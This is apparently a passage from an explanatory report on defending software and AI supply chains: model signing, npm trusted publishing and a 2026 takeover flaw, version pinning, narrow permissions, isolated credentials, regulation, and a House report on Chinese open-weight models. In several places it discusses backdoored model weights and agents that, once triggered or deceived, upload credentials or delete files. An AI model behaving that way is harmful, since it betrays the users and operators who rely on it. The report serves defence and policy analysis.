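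Fine-tuning also complicates signing, because it changes the weights and the original signature no longer matches. Whoever fine-tunes the model has to sign the new version and record which base model it came from. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, treats signing as a step towards tamper-proof records about models.

A signature cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer signed them, but it could help investigators trace the source. If researchers found a backdoor in a correctly signed file, they could rule out a stranger who had altered and re-uploaded the model. The remaining suspects would be the developer and anyone who had obtained the developer's key.

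There is little evidence that people use model signatures. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing tool, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting the standard, but NVIDIA also helped develop it, so this is weak evidence of wider demand. Signatures are also useless unless somebody checks them, and the common ways that public code loaded flagged models did not include a check.

### Trusted publishing

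Anyone who steals a traditional npm token can publish under its owner's name until the token expires or the owner cancels it. With trusted publishing, the maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token. npm checks this against the maintainer's settings and, if they match, returns a credential that expires within minutes. The maintainer's laptop therefore holds no npm token for a worm to steal.

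This would have closed the main route by which ChainDrop spread after its first wave. But turning on trusted publishing only partly protects a maintainer, because npm still accepts the old tokens unless the maintainer also selects a setting that disallows them, which npm's documentation recommends.

The same documentation's claim that the short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused" is too strong, since TanStack's attackers extracted an identity token and published with it. A short lifetime helps against a thief who sells tokens or tries them the next day, but an automated attack can use a token within seconds.

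With staged publishing, the workflow uploads a new version, which stays unavailable until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. GitHub introduced this as an option for npm in May 2026. Trusted-publishing setups created after 3 September permit staged releases by default, and maintainers decide whether to allow direct ones too. Staging would have stopped TanStack's attackers from publishing without a maintainer's approval.

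The maintainer could still approve a malicious version by mistake, or use a computer that the attackers control. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a maintainer of the JavaScript platform Node.js, describes a campaign in which strangers urged maintainers of very popular packages to install fake "review software". Its author favours requiring two people to approve a release, so that deceiving one isn't enough. However, many packages have only one maintainer, who would need to find a second person they trust.

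### The npm flaw disclosed in October 2026

The company Bloom Security found that an attacker could use trusted publishing to take over other people's npm packages without stealing anything. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains that npm identified the authorised repository by its name. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, an attacker could often claim the old name, then add a workflow file with the expected filename and use it to publish the package.

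GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same when the repository is renamed, and includes it in the identity token. npm ignored that number until the repository had published its first version, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). The flaw therefore affected maintainers who had set up trusted publishing for a repository but never used it.

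Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages several hundred per package, so most were obscure. Bloom carried out the whole attack on one of its own packages, and the malicious release would have come with valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. Golan Myers, who found the flaw, told Zorz that nobody knows whether criminals used it.

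Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new setup now expires unless the repository publishes within 48 hours, and that first release ties the setup to the repository's permanent number. In April, GitHub (2026) had warned of a similar weakness, in which the new owner of a recycled name could get into cloud services that trusted the previous owner, and it added permanent numbers to the identity tokens those services check.

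The reuse of abandoned names on Hugging Face and in skill marketplaces relied on the same mistake of trusting a name instead of its owner. One remedy is to reserve abandoned names so that nobody can claim them. GitHub does this for a repository that was copied more than 100 times in the week before its owner's account was renamed or deleted. Bloom still found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages after excluding names that could no longer be claimed, so the rule leaves many less popular projects exposed. Reserving every abandoned name would protect those too, but it would also make harmless names unavailable for good. Using permanent numbers as identifiers avoids this problem.

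Neither measure stops lookalikes, since an attacker can register a name that nobody has ever used.

### Fixed versions, narrow permissions and isolated credentials

Pinning an item to one version keeps it from changing after somebody has checked it. The safest way is to record the file's hash, so that the computer rejects any other file with the same version number. This would protect a user from a later malicious update, but not from an item that was malicious to begin with. It also doesn't cover content that an item fetches while running, as ShadyPanda's extensions did, or changes to a remote MCP server.

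Pinned versions need maintenance, because pinning also stops users from receiving security fixes. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days before suggesting an ordinary new release but suggests security fixes immediately. The incident timelines support a similar policy.

Narrow permissions limit what a payload can do. Chrome lets users restrict an extension to particular sites, so an extension allowed only on a shopping site can't read their ChatGPT conversations. A fake AI sidebar is harder to restrict, because it needs access to the pages that the user wants help with. Users can also confine an agent's skill to one project folder, so that it can't read password files elsewhere on the disk. But postmark-mcp misused its permission to send email, which an email tool must have. Stopping it would have required a narrower rule, such as a list of approved recipients.

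The surest way to protect a credential is to keep it where the untrusted program can't read it. A separate program can hold the token and carry out only approved requests on the agent's behalf. SilentCall's models would then have had no token to upload, whatever the trigger. A backdoored agent could still misuse the approved requests, for instance by deleting files it is allowed to edit, so this defence works best with narrow permissions and monitoring.

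| Defence | Malicious code | Malicious instructions | Backdoored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature or provenance, checked against the expected publisher | Stops impostors and altered copies, but not malware from the real project | The same, if the signature covers the text | Reveals swapped weights, but not a backdoor from the signer |
| Trusted publishing with tokens disallowed | Stops releases made with a stolen token, but not a hijacked workflow | The same for tools that come as packages | No direct effect on models from a hub |
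| Fixed version | Stops a later malicious update | The same, except for text fetched later | Stops a later swap |
| Reserved name or permanent number | Stops takeover of an abandoned name | The same | The same |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Limit what a deceived agent can do | Limit what a backdoored agent can do |
| Isolated credentials | Stop theft of the credential itself | The same | The same |

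The last two rows differ little between payloads because those defences act on what the attack requires, whatever its form. Against backdoored weights, they are probably more useful than any scanner now available.

### Evidence of use and effect

Adoption figures for these defences are scarce. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* found that about half of the 27 most downloaded npm packages it checked didn't use the feature. These packages are weak evidence about the millions of others. Commit also detects trusted publishing by looking for provenance, which maintainers could add to their packages before that feature existed, so the share using trusted publishing may be lower than reported.

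GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) reports that the feature supports the build services used by "a large majority of npm publishers". This majority includes publishers who could turn it on but may not have done so. PyPI and RubyGems also offer trusted publishing, but some package managers have yet to add it. Braden's *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (2026) proposed it for Apple's Swift language on 30 November and noted that Swift's package manager supported only long-lived credentials.

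Use of fixed dependency versions looks worse, at least among skills. In the collection by Pandey and colleagues, nearly all the skills that declared dependencies left at least one without a fixed version.

AI agents make such habits more important because they install packages without anyone looking at each one. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) cites Bloom's estimate that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Bloom sells protection against this risk, but most developers would not carefully review even a tenth of that number, so safe defaults are likely to help more than advice.

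Besides making npm block install scripts by default, GitHub has changed several other settings in 2026. Popular npm accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, which gives maintainers time to recover a stolen account. In June, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from modifying cached files that other workflows reuse, which blocked the method attackers had used against TanStack a month earlier.

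GitHub's description of these changes includes no before-and-after figures. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) set shorter lifetimes for tokens and scheduled the end of npm's oldest type for mid-November 2025. Nine months later, ChainDrop still found enough usable tokens to infect about 450 packages. This is discouraging, but the changes may have kept the worm from spreading further, and one attack is not enough to tell. The 72-hour lock would not have protected keyv, because the attackers took over its maintainer's GitHub account, not the npm account.

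A better test would compare how often attackers take over packages that disallow tokens and equally popular packages that accept them. npm has the data for this. Support for narrow permissions and isolated credentials still comes mainly from reasoning, which is strong, and from recommendations.

### Official guidance and law

Security agencies recommend many of the same measures. In 2024, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from four allied countries published voluntary guidance called *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It advises organisations to use signatures to confirm where model files came from and to inspect imported models in a secure environment before deploying them.

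The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for checking the outside components in their digital products, including free software. They must also keep a list of those components, called a software bill of materials. As adopted, the act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026 and to meet most other duties from 11 December 2027. Volunteers who publish free software without commercial activity are exempt, so the companies that use their packages are responsible for checking them.

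A company can use a component list to check quickly whether it has an affected version, but the list doesn't detect attacks. The legal minimum covers only the components that a product uses directly. Many companies received packages such as flat-cache only because another package depended on them, and a minimal list would omit them. AI systems need longer lists that also name models, datasets and tools. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can already describe models.

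The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. No test can certify that a model has no backdoor, so a provider would have to show that it chose its sources carefully and limited what the model could do.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation began in April with letters to companies including Anysphere, which makes Cursor. It also examined Airbnb and DoorDash. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance,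 coding and inventory.

The chairs' main argument concerns dependence on the models, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models could be harder to remove, because a company can download, adapt and rename one, then build it into a product without disclosing its origin. The terms of access can also change. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

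These concerns about suppliers are reasonable, but they are not evidence that anyone tampered with a model. The same is true of the allegation that Chinese developers copied American models by collecting huge numbers of their answers, a practice called distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes a joint warning in which US agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this. If the accusation is true, the copying harmed the American developers, but that doesn't mean the resulting models attack their users.

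The report also cites break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins did not come through a model that the banks had installed.

The finding closest to a claim of tampering is that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". SilentCall's benchmark scores showed this is true, but it applies equally to models from any country. A Chinese developer may face government pressure that an American one doesn't, which justifies more caution where a hidden backdoor would do the most damage. The possibility of such pressure shows that a government might have a motive and an opportunity to tamper with models, but it isn't evidence that one has done so.

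CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, distinguishes the Chinese state's direct use of AI systems from the risks of their spread. It argues that wide adoption can pass on security flaws and create leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This argument supports limiting dependence even if every model is exactly what its developer says it is.

Open weights also have security advantages. A company can run the model on its own computers, so its data need not reach the developer, and can keep one exact version for as long as it likes. Outside researchers can examine the weights with detectors such as Microsoft's. Customers can do none of this with a model that runs only on its developer's servers, and the developer can replace that model overnight. However, nobody can recall a downloaded open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. The House report estimates that removing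 them from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars.

The chairs, who don't object to open weights in general, recommend building American alternatives. Smalley reports that they also want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A bill that advanced in September takes a similar approach. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

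A rule based on country of origin would have done little against the attacks documented on model hubs. The malicious "Qwen2" repositories were imitations of Alibaba's releases, and the fake Privacy Filter carried the name of an American company, so a buyer who avoided every Chinese model could still have installed it. To show that a developer had tampered with its own model, researchers would need to find harmful behaviour that others could reproduce in files matching the developer's signed release.
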